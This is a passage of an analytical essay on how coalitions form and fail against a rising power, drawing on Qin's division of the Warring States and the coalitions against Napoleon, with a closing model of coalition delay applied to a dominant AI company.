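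Davis's explanation of 1866 is plausible, but it doesn't make that coalition a success for its members. Austria helped Prussia win a war and was fighting Prussia two years later, which is what a wary ally fears, whatever the cause. He is more convincing about Britain and France. They disagreed about how to keep Germany peaceful, and Britain stood by when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, but neither began to arm or ally against the other. Much of his disagreement with Waltz is about timing, since the coalition against Napoleon did dissolve, but only after decades of cooperation.

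Suspicion can weaken a coalition during a war even if the allies never fight each other afterwards. Ke and colleagues quote American staff instructions from January 1941, before the United States entered the war: "Never absent from British minds are their postwar interests, commercial and military." The instructions advised Americans to protect their own interests in the same way. Soviet leaders later suspected that the Western allies had delayed invading France so that the Red Army would suffer most of the casualties.

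Some theorists expect alliances with strong common institutions to outlast the threat that created them. Davis found that most such institutions developed after victory, so an observer cannot count on them while the fighting continues. In his cases, the victors stayed together when they agreed on what the peace should look like, as the monarchies that defeated Napoleon did, and fell out when they wanted different political orders in the same territory. Whether allies agree on the peace is often visible before the rival is defeated.

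## Keeping the rival from dividing the members: the six states against Qin

In the fourth century BC seven large states competed for land in China. Qin lay in the west, Qi in the east, Chu in the south and Yan in the north, with Han, Wei and Zhao between them. Qin was one of the weaker ones. Wei had taken strategic land from it along the Yellow River, and between 656 and 357 BC Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. In 356 BC it began to reform its government and went on the offensive, and 135 years later it had conquered the other six.

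Hui estimates that the six states together could match Qin until about 257 BC. From the 330s BC, some statesmen promoted a policy called *hezong*, under which the weaker states would unite against Qin. Qin responded with *lianheng*, a policy of dividing them.

### Fifty-one wars and eight allied responses

Between 356 and 221 BC Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers and won 47 of them. Other states responded to these wars with alliances only eight times. Qin defeated or dissolved five of the alliances, and the other three beat Qin, but not decisively enough to stop its rise. Most of the time Qin could fight its opponents one at a time, which gives the stronger side a large advantage under Lanchester's square law.

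The six states fought each other in another 27 of the 95 wars. Hui thinks this figure is too low because it leaves out wars between states that had already lost their great-power status. Qin often invaded while its targets were fighting one another. The strategist Zhang Yi told Qin's king that *hezong* could not work, since "even blood brothers fight over money".

Hu (2015), in *A Quantitative Study of Alliance Structures in the Warring States*, traced the alliances year by year from 453 to 221 BC and found none in 146 of the 233 years. The six states never all allied against Qin. The largest alliances had five members, with either Qi or Chu missing. The record was worst from 266 BC onwards, when the danger was greatest, with an alliance in place at the end of only six of the remaining 46 years.

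### How conquest fed further conquest

Qin took most of its reforms from other states, especially Wei, but applied them more thoroughly. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and built an administration that reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence. It conscripted the same men, rewarded victories with land and honours, and punished desertion with torture or death.

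With these reforms, Qin did not need allies, so it did not have to share spoils or risk partners deserting it. Hui contrasts Qin with Napoleon, who depended on allies for half of the 600,000 troops he led into Russia in 1812. Qin raised 600,000 troops from its own population for its last war against Chu, although France alone may have had more people than all the Warring States combined.

Conquest usually gets harder as an army moves farther from home and has more hostile territory to hold. Qin limited these difficulties by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. It turned conquered areas into counties that supplied taxes and soldiers. It also killed large numbers of defeated soldiers so that their states could not recover quickly.

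A rival that can absorb the resources it takes needs only half as many to draw level as one that can only destroy them, because each unit it gains is also one that its opponents lose. Suppose Qin had started with 25 units of resources and the six states with 75 between them. Qin would have had to destroy 50 units to draw level, but absorbing 25 would have been enough.

Qin's victories also set its opponents against each other. Qi Haixia notes in *Balancing in Ancient China* that states which had lost land to Qin often tried to make up for it by taking land from other states. In 251 BC Yan attacked Zhao, which was exhausted from fighting Qin. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up territory without a fight. Hui calls such effects positive feedback, in which one change sets off more change in the same direction, the opposite of what balancing is supposed to do.

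### How Qin split its opponents

A wedge strategy is a rival's effort to prevent, split or weaken a coalition. Crawford argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) that expansionist states use concessions to isolate their opponents, by inducing other states to side with them, leave the resistance to others, or stay out of the conflict. *Soft wedging* (Wang and Li, 2025) lists four aims that Crawford distinguishes: winning a member over to the divider's side, moving it to neutrality, loosening its ties to its allies, and stopping an alliance from forming. The divider can use rewards or threats. Crawford expects rewards to work better, because threats may drive a state closer to its allies.

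Qin's first success in dividing its rivals came against an alliance that Wei led with Han and Zhao in 344 BC. According to Hu, a Qin envoy persuaded Wei's ruler to proclaim himself king, which angered Han and Zhao so much that they left the alliance.

In 312 BC the two strongest states, Qi and Chu, were allies, and Qin's king promised Chu 600 *li* of land if it broke with Qi. Chu did so, and Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks on Qin and lost both, and Qi did not help. By the end of the war Chu had lost 600 *li* and two cities. (One *li* was about half a kilometre. Historians disagree whether the figure means 600 square *li*, about 140 square kilometres, or a square with sides of 600 *li*, about 86,000.) Chu's mistake was to give up its ally before receiving the land. It had reason to distrust Qin, because three decades earlier a Qin general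 had invited Wei's commander to peace talks and taken him prisoner.

The coalition that crushed Qi in 284 BC grew out of an attempt to stop Qin. In 288 BC the kings of Qin and Qi agreed to call themselves emperors and attack Zhao together. Qi's king then changed his mind, dropped the title and organised five states against Qin. Their army was marching when he heard that a Zhao general and Wei's chief minister might be planning a surprise attack on Qi, and he called his troops home. By the end of 287 BC he had made a separate deal with Qin that left him free to annex Song, a rich smaller state. His conquest of Song in 286 BC made Qi look like the greater danger. Qin allied with Zhao the next year, and in 284 BC Qin, Zhao, Yan, Han and Wei attacked Qi.

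In Hu's account, Yan also helped create this division. It wanted revenge on Qi and needed allies, so an adviser secretly working for Yan encouraged Qi to attack Song. Yan got its revenge, and Qin got rid of its strongest competitor with the help of four states it would later conquer.

Qin twice used bribery to remove an enemy commander it could not beat. It attacked Zhao in 262 BC and made no headway for two years, so it bribed high officials at Zhao's court to have their capable commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat. Qin used the same method against the alliance of 247 BC, the only one against it with a unified command. It bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the alliance's commander, a Wei general, planned to seize the throne. Qin only had to frighten Wei's king, who had his own reasons to worry about a victorious general, rather than deceive all five allies.

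Hu blames the end of this alliance on Wei itself, which attacked Han in 246 BC and then quarrelled with Chu over land belonging to Qi. Both accounts may be right, since the allies were less restrained once they had lost their joint commander. But if Wei would have turned on Han anyway, the rumour only made the alliance break up sooner.

Qin also made friends with distant states while it attacked nearby ones. Before a massive invasion of Chu in 279 BC, it asked Zhao for a peace agreement so that Zhao would not attack it from behind. Zhao agreed, although Qin was by then plainly the greatest threat to everyone. Hu adds that Qin in turn allowed Zhao to attack Wei. Qin seized the western half of Chu, and 17 years later it invaded Zhao. Each agreement gave the distant state some years of peace, but fewer states were left to help it when Qin finally attacked.

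When rewards and deception were not enough, Qin used force. In 254 BC it compelled Wei to leave an alliance that had beaten Qin three years earlier. Yasuhiro Izumikawa, another theorist of wedge strategies, argues that states usually prefer rewards and turn to coercion when a target's alignment with their adversary seriously threatens them. The episode fits this pattern, but few states trying to split an alliance have Qin's advantage of facing a much weaker neighbour whose allies do not come to its rescue.

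By 238 BC Qin had split the coalition by taking so much of Wei's land that Zhao and Yan in the north could no longer join up with Han and Wei. The minister Li Si then urged the king to move fast, warning that delay would give the others time to recover and form another alliance. From 236 BC Qin combined large campaigns with generous bribes, and the six states fought separately. Han fell in 230 BC, followed by Zhao, Wei, Chu and Yan. Qi, which had stayed neutral while the other five fell, lasted until 221 BC.

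### Eleven coalitions

Qi Haixia lists eleven coalitions of the period, three of them against Wei or Qi and eight against Qin. The table's fourth column shows whether she judged that the target was violently annexing a large state.

| Years BC | Target | Members | Annexing a large state? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | Wei | Qi, Chu, Qin, Zhao | Yes | Succeeded |
| 342 | Wei | Qi, Han, Zhao, Qin | Yes | Succeeded |
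| 318 | Qin | Wei, Han, Zhao; Yan and Chu without troops | No | Failed |
| 298–296 | Qin | Qi, Han, Wei | No | Succeeded |
| 294–286 | Qin | Han, Wei | No | Failed |
| 287 | Qin | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | No | Succeeded |
| 284 | Qi | Qin, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Yes | Succeeded |
| 274 | Qin | Qi, Wei | Yes | Failed |
| 259–257 | Qin | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Yes | Succeeded |
| 247 | Qin | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | No | Succeeded |
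| 241 | Qin | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | No | Failed |

In Qi Haixia's list, all three coalitions against Wei and Qi succeeded, but only four of the eight against Qin did. Hui counts one fewer success against Qin, and the most likely reason is the coalition of 287 BC. Its army went home without reaching Qin, and Hu classes it as a failure. But it scared Qin's king into giving up the title of emperor and returning land to Zhao and Wei, so calling it a success is also reasonable. The lists may also differ because Hui counts allied responses to wars that Qin started, while Qi Haixia includes coalitions that marched on Qin first.

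None of the eight coalitions against Qin stopped it for good. The coalition that won in 296 BC spent almost three years breaking through the Hangu Pass, Qin's main defence in the east, and forced Qin to ask for peace. Two years later Qi abandoned its allies Han and Wei and made an agreement with Qin.

The contrast between Qin and the other two targets is also weaker than it looks. If the seven successes had fallen at random among the eleven coalitions, all three coalitions against Wei and Qi would have succeeded about 21% of the time. Qin also belonged to all three, so the other states had a strong partner against Wei and Qi that they lacked when they fought Qin.

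### Four explanations of Qin's victory

Hui explains Qin's victory by its reforms and its strategy of dividing opponents. Hui contrasts Qin with France and the Habsburgs, the first would-be conquerors in early modern Europe, which took easier ways to raise armies and weakened themselves in the long run by hiring mercenaries, borrowing heavily and selling public offices. Qi Haixia objects that this reasoning confuses cause and effect, and cites the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who points out that early Chinese states also took self-defeating measures. But an observer in 350 BC could have seen that Qin was taxing and conscripting its people directly, without knowing who would win. The objection would be serious if Hui called a reform strengthening only because the state that adopted it later won.

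Qi Haixia's own explanation is that Qin avoided alarming the other states. She argues that they tolerated a winner taking cities from a major power or annexing a medium-sized one, but punished any state that tried to annex a major power outright. The states of Wei and Qi tried this early. Qin took land piece by piece and did not annex the large states until none of them could resist.

This explains why the five states turned on Qi in 284 BC, when Qin was already about as strong. But her table gives the idea only limited support. Coalitions succeeded four times out of five when the target was annexing a large state and three times out of six when it was not, and the whole difference comes from the cases against Wei and Qi. Against Qin, coalitions succeeded in one of two attempts when it was annexing a large state and three of six when it was not. In 274 BC, when she codes Qin as annexing a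 large state, only Qi and Wei joined forces against it.

She also points to the lack of a steady organiser, the role Britain played against France. Qi was the natural candidate because it was strong, on the edge of the system and proud of its past leadership. It had led the campaigns to save Zhao and Han from Wei, and it joined the coalitions of 298 and 287 BC. After its defeat in 284 BC, it stayed out of the last three coalitions. Two of those still succeeded, so the other states could win a campaign without Qi, but they could not stay together afterwards. The alliance of 257 BC broke up within three years and that of 247 BC within two.

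The political scientist Jørgen Møller looked for the answer in the states' internal politics. He compared Qin with the Habsburgs and, in Qi Haixia's summary, found that strong privileged groups limited what European governments could do, while Chinese rulers faced no such groups and built powerful states, one of which eventually unified the country. This may explain why a Chinese conqueror could extract so much and hold what it took. It does less to explain why that conqueror was Qin, since by this account the states of Qi and Wei also had strong governments.

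Political ideas may also have helped Qin. A coalition defends its members' independence, but Pines argues in *Serving All-under-Heaven* that the period's leading intellectuals put the common good of the whole Chinese world above that of any single state and saw unification as the only legitimate way to end the wars. This belief probably did more to make people accept Qin's victory than to bring it about, since kings who shared it could still prefer to unify the states themselves.

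Of these explanations, Hui's covers most of the sequence, because it explains both how Qin grew and why it so seldom faced a united opponent. But Qin's tricks worked as well as they did because the six states wanted each other's land. Chu broke with Qi for territory, Qi gave up a coalition to take Song, and Zhao attacked Wei while letting Qin invade Chu.

### Warning signs and countermeasures

The clearest warning sign is a separate offer to one member, especially a strong one, that requires it to leave the coalition before it receives what it was promised. The coalition can ask its members to report such offers. It can also try to match them, since Crawford's book *The Power to Divide* describes wedging as a "bidding war" in which the divider competes with others over the target. If the coalition cannot match an offer, it can point out that the rival may not keep its promise. A member tempted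 to leave should insist on receiving the promised reward first.

Another sign is that members start to see one of their own as the main threat. Their fear may be justified, and Qi's neighbours had some reason for it in 284 BC. But before they attack, they should compare what they would gain with what the rival would gain. Weakening Qi without destroying it might have given its neighbours security and still left a state strong enough to oppose Qin.

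Peace offers to distant members are suspicious when they come just before an attack on a nearer one. The usual remedy is a promise that an attack on one member will bring in all the others. A rival may also take land in pieces too small to seem worth a war, so members can agree beforehand how much loss they will tolerate.

Rumours about a successful commander also deserve suspicion, especially if they reach only one government. The allies of 247 BC might have kept their general if the king of Wei had needed their consent to dismiss him. But few rulers would accept such a rule, because a general they cannot dismiss really could threaten them.

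Modern attempts to divide alliances have been less successful than Qin's. CNA's *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022) examined six attempts to pull American allies away from the United States between 2013 and 2021. Russia targeted Germany, Greece and Turkey, and China targeted South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Both often began with rewards and, when those failed, turned to coercion and subversion, which seldom worked and sometimes pushed the allies closer together. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these allies had a very powerful protector, which none of Qin's neighbours had.

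A rival can also divide a coalition with words alone. Wang and Li call this "soft wedging" and find it in China's response to closer ties between Japan and South Korea. Chinese officials reminded South Koreans of their historical grievances against Japan, without offering or threatening anything. This tactic takes few resources and is easy to deny, but its effect is hard to measure. It did not prevent the 2023 Camp David summit, where the United States, Japan and South Korea sought to establish annual high-level meetings and military exercises. Coalition members can protect themselves by settling old disputes before the rival brings them up.

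Early cooperation can also affect how the rival treats each member. The dissertation *Accommodation or Coercion* argues that a great power chooses between rewards and threats based on how much leverage it has over the target and how closely the target already cooperates with the great power's adversary. A coalition can reduce that leverage by replacing the markets or supplies a member gets from the rival, and it can deepen cooperation before the rival makes its first offer.

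Coalitions can also divide their enemies. Crawford notes that defenders make concessions to lesser enemies to keep them from joining the main one, as Britain tried and failed to do with Italy in the late 1930s.

All of these measures were a burden, and the philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of the six states, thought the burden too heavy. He warned that states which kept rescuing weak neighbours would exhaust themselves. His warning applies most strongly to a state that acts alone. When Qin besieged Zhao's capital, Handan, Chu and Wei together drove Qin back in 257 BC, and Zhao survived for another 29 years.

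## Pooling money and command: the coalitions against Napoleon

Between 1792 and 1815, seven coalitions fought France. The first five failed, the sixth forced Napoleon to abdicate in 1814, and the seventh defeated him at Waterloo after he returned from exile. Unlike Qin's opponents, these coalitions had a steady organiser in Britain. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts 22 years of war between Britain and France, compared with about 13 each for Austria and Russia and eight for Prussia.

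| Coalition | Main members | Stayed out or changed sides | How it ended | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Netherlands | Prussia made peace in 1795; Spain joined France | Austria made peace | France raised mass armies while the allies pursued separate aims |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Prussia stayed out; Russia left | Austria made peace in 1801, Britain in 1802 | No common goal, then Austrian defeats |
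| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden | Prussia stayed out; Bavaria sided with France | Austria made peace | Napoleon beat one Austrian army before the Russians arrived |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Austria stayed out | Prussia and Russia made peace | Napoleon beat Prussia first, then Russia |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain, Spain, Portugal | Prussia stayed out; Russia was nominally France's ally | Austria made peace | Austria fought almost alone in central Europe |
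| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Britain, Sweden, Spain, Portugal, Austria | Austria joined in August 1813; Bavaria left Napoleon in October | Napoleon abdicated | All the other great powers fought him at once |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia, Netherlands | No great power stayed out | Napoleon abdicated again | The allies renewed their commitments at once |

### Why the first five failed

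Until 1813, Austria, Prussia and Russia never all had armies in the field against France at the same time. Even allies often met Napoleon separately. In 1805 he captured an Austrian army at Ulm while the Russians were still marching to join it, and a year later he routed the Prussians at Jena before Russia could help them.

Whiteneck lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition. He traces eight of them to French victories, occupation or the threat of invasion, and the other two to a quarrel over Poland and to Tsar Paul's hostility to Britain. France mostly broke coalitions by beating their members, whereas Qin had often bought its opponents off. The list omits states that declined to join, such as Prussia in 1805. Prussia had been at peace with France for ten years by then, so a recent defeat does not explain its choice.

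Whiteneck uses a small game to explain when states joined. A continental state chooses whether to join a coalition, France chooses whether to threaten or reward it, and each side ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). France does better by threatening, whatever the other state does. The threatened state's ranking depends on Britain:

| Threatened state's choice | Britain not actively helping | Britain actively helping |
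|---|---|---|
| Joins the coalition | 1 | 4 |
| Stays out | 2 | 1 |

The state therefore joins only if Britain provides money, ships and troops as well as promises. Whiteneck chose the rankings himself, so the game clarifies his argument but does not test it. In 1805 Britain was already paying for armies on the Continent, but Prussia stayed out.

Continental governments had some reason to doubt Britain. Esdaile writes in *Coalition Diplomacy in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* that at the beginning of 1808 Britain was doing little more than fighting the French navy, blockading coasts and seizing sugar islands. Risings in Spain and Portugal that year gave the British army a secure place to fight. Spanish forces then tied down at least two-thirds of the French troops in the peninsula, and from 1810 Portuguese soldiers made up about a third of the army under the British commander,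 Wellington. But British governments did not try to build a general coalition between 1807 and 1812, because they feared it would only give Napoleon more victories.

### Losses in Russia and the spring of 1813

Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with about 600,000 men. Only 93,000 returned, according to *Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany*, and more than half of them were Austrians and Prussians, whose governments soon turned against him. He also lost 180,000 horses. In February 1813 Prussia abandoned its alliance with France and joined Russia.

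By the end of April Napoleon had assembled almost 200,000 men, and in May he defeated the Russians and Prussians twice. He outnumbered them by about 145,000 to 88,000 at Lützen and by 144,000 to 96,000 at Bautzen. But he lost roughly twice as many men as they did, and he had too little cavalry to pursue them.

The defeats nearly split the new coalition. Russia's commander wanted to rest his army in Poland, which would have forced the Prussians to follow him or face Napoleon alone. Tsar Alexander overruled him and kept the army close to Austria, whose support both allies wanted. In June the allies and Napoleon agreed to an armistice, later extended to 17 August.

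### Austria's entry

Austria was still formally Napoleon's ally. Its foreign minister, Metternich, feared that a French defeat would leave Russia dominant, so he offered to mediate. In June Napoleon told Metternich he would rather die than give up a handful of soil. Sked, in *Austria, Prussia and the Wars of Liberation, 1813-1814*, explains that Napoleon believed other monarchs could lose a war and keep their thrones, but that he could not.

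Austria declared war in August, after the mediation failed. It had used the armistice to train an army that its chief of staff, Radetzky, had been preparing for years. Napoleon had limited Austria to 150,000 troops after its defeat in 1809, so Radetzky had kept officers and sergeants who could quickly train recruits when war came.

Sked estimates that the allies then had 570,000 combat troops against Napoleon's 410,000. Austria provided 289,000 troops. If the allied total includes all of them, the other members had only 281,000, about two-thirds of Napoleon's strength. These figures are uncertain. A Prussian staff officer said that Russia exaggerated its numbers, and a British observer thought that Austria never put more than 50,000 men into the field. But unless the estimates are badly wrong, Austria's choice determined which side had more troops.

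### British money and weapons

Whiteneck puts British subsidies at £9.5 million for 1793–1802 and £23.25 million for 1803–12. In 1813 alone Britain provided about £10.4 million in money and equipment. Riley (2012), in *World War 1812–1815*, calculates that this was about a fifth of its defence spending. Nester (2023), in *Of Blood and Treasure*, attributes Britain's ability to pay to a century of changes, including new methods in farming, trade, finance and manufacturing.

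Hansard's *HC Deb 17 November 1813 vol 27 cc132-56* records the aid that Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, described to Parliament. The table also includes figures for Russia from the military history site Weapons and Warfare and for Prussia from Riley.

| Recipient | British aid arranged in 1813 |
|---|---|
| Spain | About £2 million in money and supplies |
| Portugal | £2 million |
| Russia | £1.33 million, plus about £3.3 million in credit |
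| Prussia | £0.66 million, plus about £1.7 million in credit |
| Sweden | £1 million |
| Austria | £1 million in bills of credit, plus 100,000 muskets |
| Sicily | £0.4 million |

Riley gives £7 million for Austria, but his figures for individual countries add up to more than his total, so Castlereagh's much lower figure is more credible. Britain also sent 900,000 muskets abroad that year, more than half of them to Spain and Portugal.

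This money mattered more to the recipients than its share of British spending suggests. According to Weapons and Warfare, Russia's subsidy and credit should have covered nearly all its planned costs in Germany for the rest of 1813, though the cash arrived slowly. The money also gave Britain influence over the peace. In treaties signed at Reichenbach in June, Russia and Prussia promised not to make a separate peace. British representatives made clear that payments would continue only while the allies kept Britain fully informed.

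Britain had made a similar offer in 1805. Isegoria's *Payments to allies amounted to 14 per cent of British government revenue* (2025) quotes the historian Andrew Roberts, who writes that Britain agreed to pay Russia £1.25 million for every 100,000 men it fielded. That was £12.50 a soldier, slightly more than the roughly £11 Britain promised its main allies in 1814. The coalition still collapsed within months. Subsidies could keep an army in the field, but Napoleon could still reach it before its allies did.

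### The Trachenberg plan

The rulers of Russia and Prussia met Sweden's crown prince, Bernadotte, at Trachenberg in Silesia and on 12 July 1813 adopted a plan for the autumn. History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813* summarises its main idea as avoiding battle with Napoleon himself and attacking his marshals and supply lines instead. If he advanced on one of the three allied armies, that army would fall back and draw him after it while the other two moved against his flanks and rear. Napoleon could command only one army at a time, so he always left weaker commanders exposed elsewhere. Once these attacks had worn the French down, the allies would unite for a decisive battle.

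Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the plan. Sked argues that the version agreed at Trachenberg required only the army in Silesia to retreat, and that Radetzky's own plan, which the allies accepted soon afterwards, extended this rule to all three armies. The conference volume *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare* instead describes allied staffs working separately and reaching much the same conclusions.

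The allies also mixed their troops. The main army, under the Austrian general Schwarzenberg, combined 220,000 Austrians, Russians and Prussians. The Prussian general Blücher led 105,000 Russians and Prussians in Silesia, and Bernadotte led 140,000 men from several countries in the north. Mixing the troops made it harder for Napoleon to defeat one country at a time, and harder for any government to use its army only for its own ends.

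*Napoleon and the Struggle for Germany* gives the results of the first three weeks:

| Battle in 1813 | French commander | Winner | French losses | Allied losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossbeeren, 23 August | Oudinot | Allies | Over 3,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald | Allies | 30,000, including the retreat | Under 1,000 |
| Dresden, 26–27 August | Napoleon | French | 10,000 | 38,000 |
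| Kulm, 29–30 August | Vandamme | Allies | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney | Allies | 21,500 | 9,700 |

The allies won every battle except Dresden, where Napoleon arrived unexpectedly while Schwarzenberg was attacking the city. In less than a month the French lost 150,000 men, and another 50,000 fell sick. Napoleon wore out many of his troops by marching them back and forth after armies that withdrew as he approached.

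### Leipzig and the quarrels over command

The allied armies closed in on Napoleon at Leipzig and fought him there from 16 to 19 October. Sked counts 361,000 allied troops against 202,000 French, and puts allied losses at 54,000 and French losses at 60,000. Another article on Weapons and Warfare gives similar figures of over 365,000 troops against barely 195,000. Riley estimates that Napoleon crossed the Rhine afterwards with only 80,000 fighting men, of whom perhaps two-thirds were fit for battle.

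Schwarzenberg commanded all the allied forces in name, but three monarchs travelled with his headquarters and brought their own military advisers. Major decisions went to councils of war, where he got his way in only nine of 17. Alexander wanted the supreme command for himself, and some Russian generals ignored Schwarzenberg's orders.

These problems nearly saved Napoleon after the allies invaded France. In February 1814 Blücher's army set off towards Paris and broke off communications with Schwarzenberg. Napoleon caught its corps one after another and inflicted 15,000 losses. The alarmed monarchs asked him for a ceasefire, but he demanded better peace terms.

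### The Treaty of Chaumont

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia tightened their alliance at Chaumont on 1 March 1814. The text appears in Hansard's *HC Deb 02 May 1814 vol 27 cc622-31*. If France rejected the peace terms on offer, the four powers agreed to the following:

- Each would keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons. Britain could use foreign troops in its pay or give money instead.
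- Britain would pay £5 million for 1814, in monthly instalments, divided equally among the other three.
- None would negotiate or make peace with France separately.
- If France attacked one of them after the war, each of the others would send 60,000 men. This defensive alliance would last 20 years, and the members could extend it.

The treaty also let Britain pay instead of sending soldiers to the post-war force, at £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman. Replacing its whole contingent of 50,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry would cost £1.3 million a year. Each power could send officers to the others' armies to report on operations, which made it harder for a government to take the money and hold its troops back.

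The Treaty of Chaumont helped the allies recover from Blücher's defeats, and they entered Paris on 31 March 1814. The treaty came more than four months after Leipzig, so it cannot explain the victories of 1813. Its ban on a separate peace was not new. When the four powers renewed their alliance after Waterloo, in a treaty printed in The Gazette, they again relied on Chaumont's troop obligations.

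### Why the sixth coalition won

One explanation for the Sixth Coalition's success is better coordination. Kuehn compares it with the Second Coalition and, according to Blackwell's summary, attributes the earlier failure to the lack of a common goal. By 1813 the allies shared the aim of liberating Germany, and during the armistice they agreed on a joint strategy. Esdaile also stresses their war council, single commander and agreed minimum war aims. He thinks the members of earlier coalitions competed for provinces and thrones, while those of the Sixth faced a danger that threatened them all.

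Sked discusses the historian Tim Blanning's simpler suggestion that the allies won because they had more men. Superior numbers were probably necessary, since the coalition lost in the spring when it had fewer men, but they were not sufficient. At Dresden 215,000 allied soldiers lost to 135,000 French, and in February 1814 Blücher's isolated corps lost even though the coalition's combined forces were much larger than Napoleon's army.

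French exhaustion, especially the loss of so many horses, also helped the coalition. But Napoleon won battles in May 1813, only months after returning from Russia, so his losses there had not made defeat certain.

The allies had also copied the French use of army corps and massed artillery, and Prussia had created a national militia. Sked gives reasons not to overrate these reforms. Austria raised its own militia in 1809 and still lost, and many of Prussia's militiamen began the autumn campaign barefoot, some armed only with pikes. The reforms probably helped most by letting Austria and Prussia expand their armies quickly once they decided to fight.

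The historian Paul Schroeder argues that states first tried hiding from the conflict, accommodating France or siding with it, and united against Napoleon only when he left them no tolerable peace. Whiteneck objects that most of them gave in to France only after it had beaten them, so their submission is little evidence of what they wanted.

Whiteneck is right about many of the states that left, but Schroeder better explains those that stayed out and how the last coalition formed. Prussia's king would have preferred neutrality even in 1813, and Austria tried to mediate before it fought. Castlereagh told Parliament that only the failure of that mediation could have brought Austria in. Even after Leipzig, the allies were willing to leave Napoleon on his throne. Esdaile thinks Napoleon could have split them with a more sensible policy.

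Schroeder's argument explains why Austria joined the coalition, and the troop numbers show why its entry mattered. The Trachenberg plan explains how the allies used their advantage without letting Napoleon defeat them separately.

### What the comparison can show

Comparing the sixth coalition with the first five cannot show how much each cause contributed, because several things changed at once between 1809 and 1813. France was weaker, its enemies were better organised, Britain was paying more, and all three eastern powers fought together. The coalitions are also not independent cases, since the same few states fought France each time and learned from their defeats.

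The spring and autumn campaigns of 1813 make a better comparison because they were only months apart. French losses in Russia and most of the Prussian reforms came before both campaigns, so neither can fully explain why the allies lost the first and won the second. The main differences were Austria's entry, the joint plan and extra time for training, though Napoleon also used the armistice to rebuild his army. Since the allies gained all three advantages in the same summer, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

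### Choices about money, command and war aims

A coalition with one rich member can let that member act as paymaster. This avoids arguments over each member's share, and the paymaster can stop paying a member that defects. Britain suited the role because it wanted no territory on the Continent. But the coalition then risks depending on one government's priorities. Britain resisted paying subsidies in 1806 and 1807, when Prussia and Russia were facing Napoleon. Shared funding reduces this risk but gives every member a chance to free-ride. Either way, monthly payments tied to troops in the field are harder to misuse than a lump sum. Castlereagh thought military supplies were the most useful aid.

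A single commander can act faster than a committee, but a coalition's members have to agree on one. The largest contributor will usually want the post. Metternich insisted on an Austrian, arguing that whichever power fielded 300,000 men was the leader and the rest were auxiliaries. Members who cannot accept one commander can agree on rules instead. Under the Trachenberg plan, each general knew what to do when Napoleon approached and did not have to wait for orders. These rules work only if the armies keep each other informed, which Blücher's army failed to do in 1814.

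Fixing war aims early makes it harder for the rival to tempt members with separate offers, but it can also keep hesitant states out. Austria would probably not have joined if the allies had first required it to help overthrow Napoleon. Leaving the aims open caused trouble later. Prussia's king saw no reason to cross the Rhine, and when Alexander proposed making Bernadotte king of France, Metternich threatened to stop the war. A coalition can reduce both risks if its members agree early to meet each other's minimum needs and not to make peace separately. The allies did this in 1813 and left open who would rule France until their armies were inside the country.

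## Acting before the rival is out of reach

The allies of 1813 agreed on subsidies and a war plan within one summer, but by then they had been fighting France on and off for two decades. A coalition facing a growing rival for the first time must notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out while the rival keeps growing.

### The coalition's delay and the rival's doubling time

Suppose a rival has 30 units of resources and the other actors have a combined 70, which stays constant. They need 18 months to form a coalition and act, with perhaps six spent recognising the threat, nine negotiating and three deploying their resources. The rival catches up after 1.22 doublings (log₂(70 ÷ 30)), so it overtakes the others before they can act if its resources double faster than about every 14.7 months (18 ÷ 1.22). If its resources double every two years, it takes 29 months to catch up, which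 leaves the coalition 11 months to spare. If they double every six months, it catches up in just over seven months, soon after negotiations begin.

| Situation | Doublings until the rival draws level | Fastest doubling time the coalition can cope with |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay, starting when the rival has 30 | 1.22 | 14.7 months |
| Members start one doubling earlier, when the rival has 15 | 2.22 | 8.1 months |
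| Advance agreements cut the delay to six months | 1.22 | 4.9 months |
| Earlier start and advance agreements | 2.22 | 2.7 months |
| 18-month delay, but members can use only two-thirds of their resources | 0.64 | 28 months |

Early warning is less valuable when the rival grows faster. A coalition that starts one doubling earlier gains two years against a rival that doubles every two years, but only three months against one that doubles every three months. Advance agreements save 12 months in either case. So against a rival that doubles in less than a year, members gain more from agreeing on their response beforehand than from noticing the danger one doubling sooner.

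Coalition members can agree in advance on what will trigger a response, what each will contribute and who will command. The great powers had done much of this at Chaumont, so they could renew their terms within weeks when Napoleon returned from exile in 1815. Proposals for AI treaties among middle powers have a similar purpose.

If the rival's growth is accelerating, the coalition's members have less time than its latest doubling in the example suggests, though they have more if they are growing too.

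### Escape velocity

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an August 2026 essay, applies the same reasoning to AI. It responds to a public conversation between the investor Gavin Baker and representatives of the AI company Anthropic about whether one company could come to dominate the economy. In the essay, an actor reaches "escape velocity" if it passes a self-sustaining threshold of power before threatened actors can recognise the threat, coordinate and use their own power against it. The outcome depends on how much power the actor has, how fast it gains more, how much power the others have in total, and how ready they are to combine (their "coalescability").

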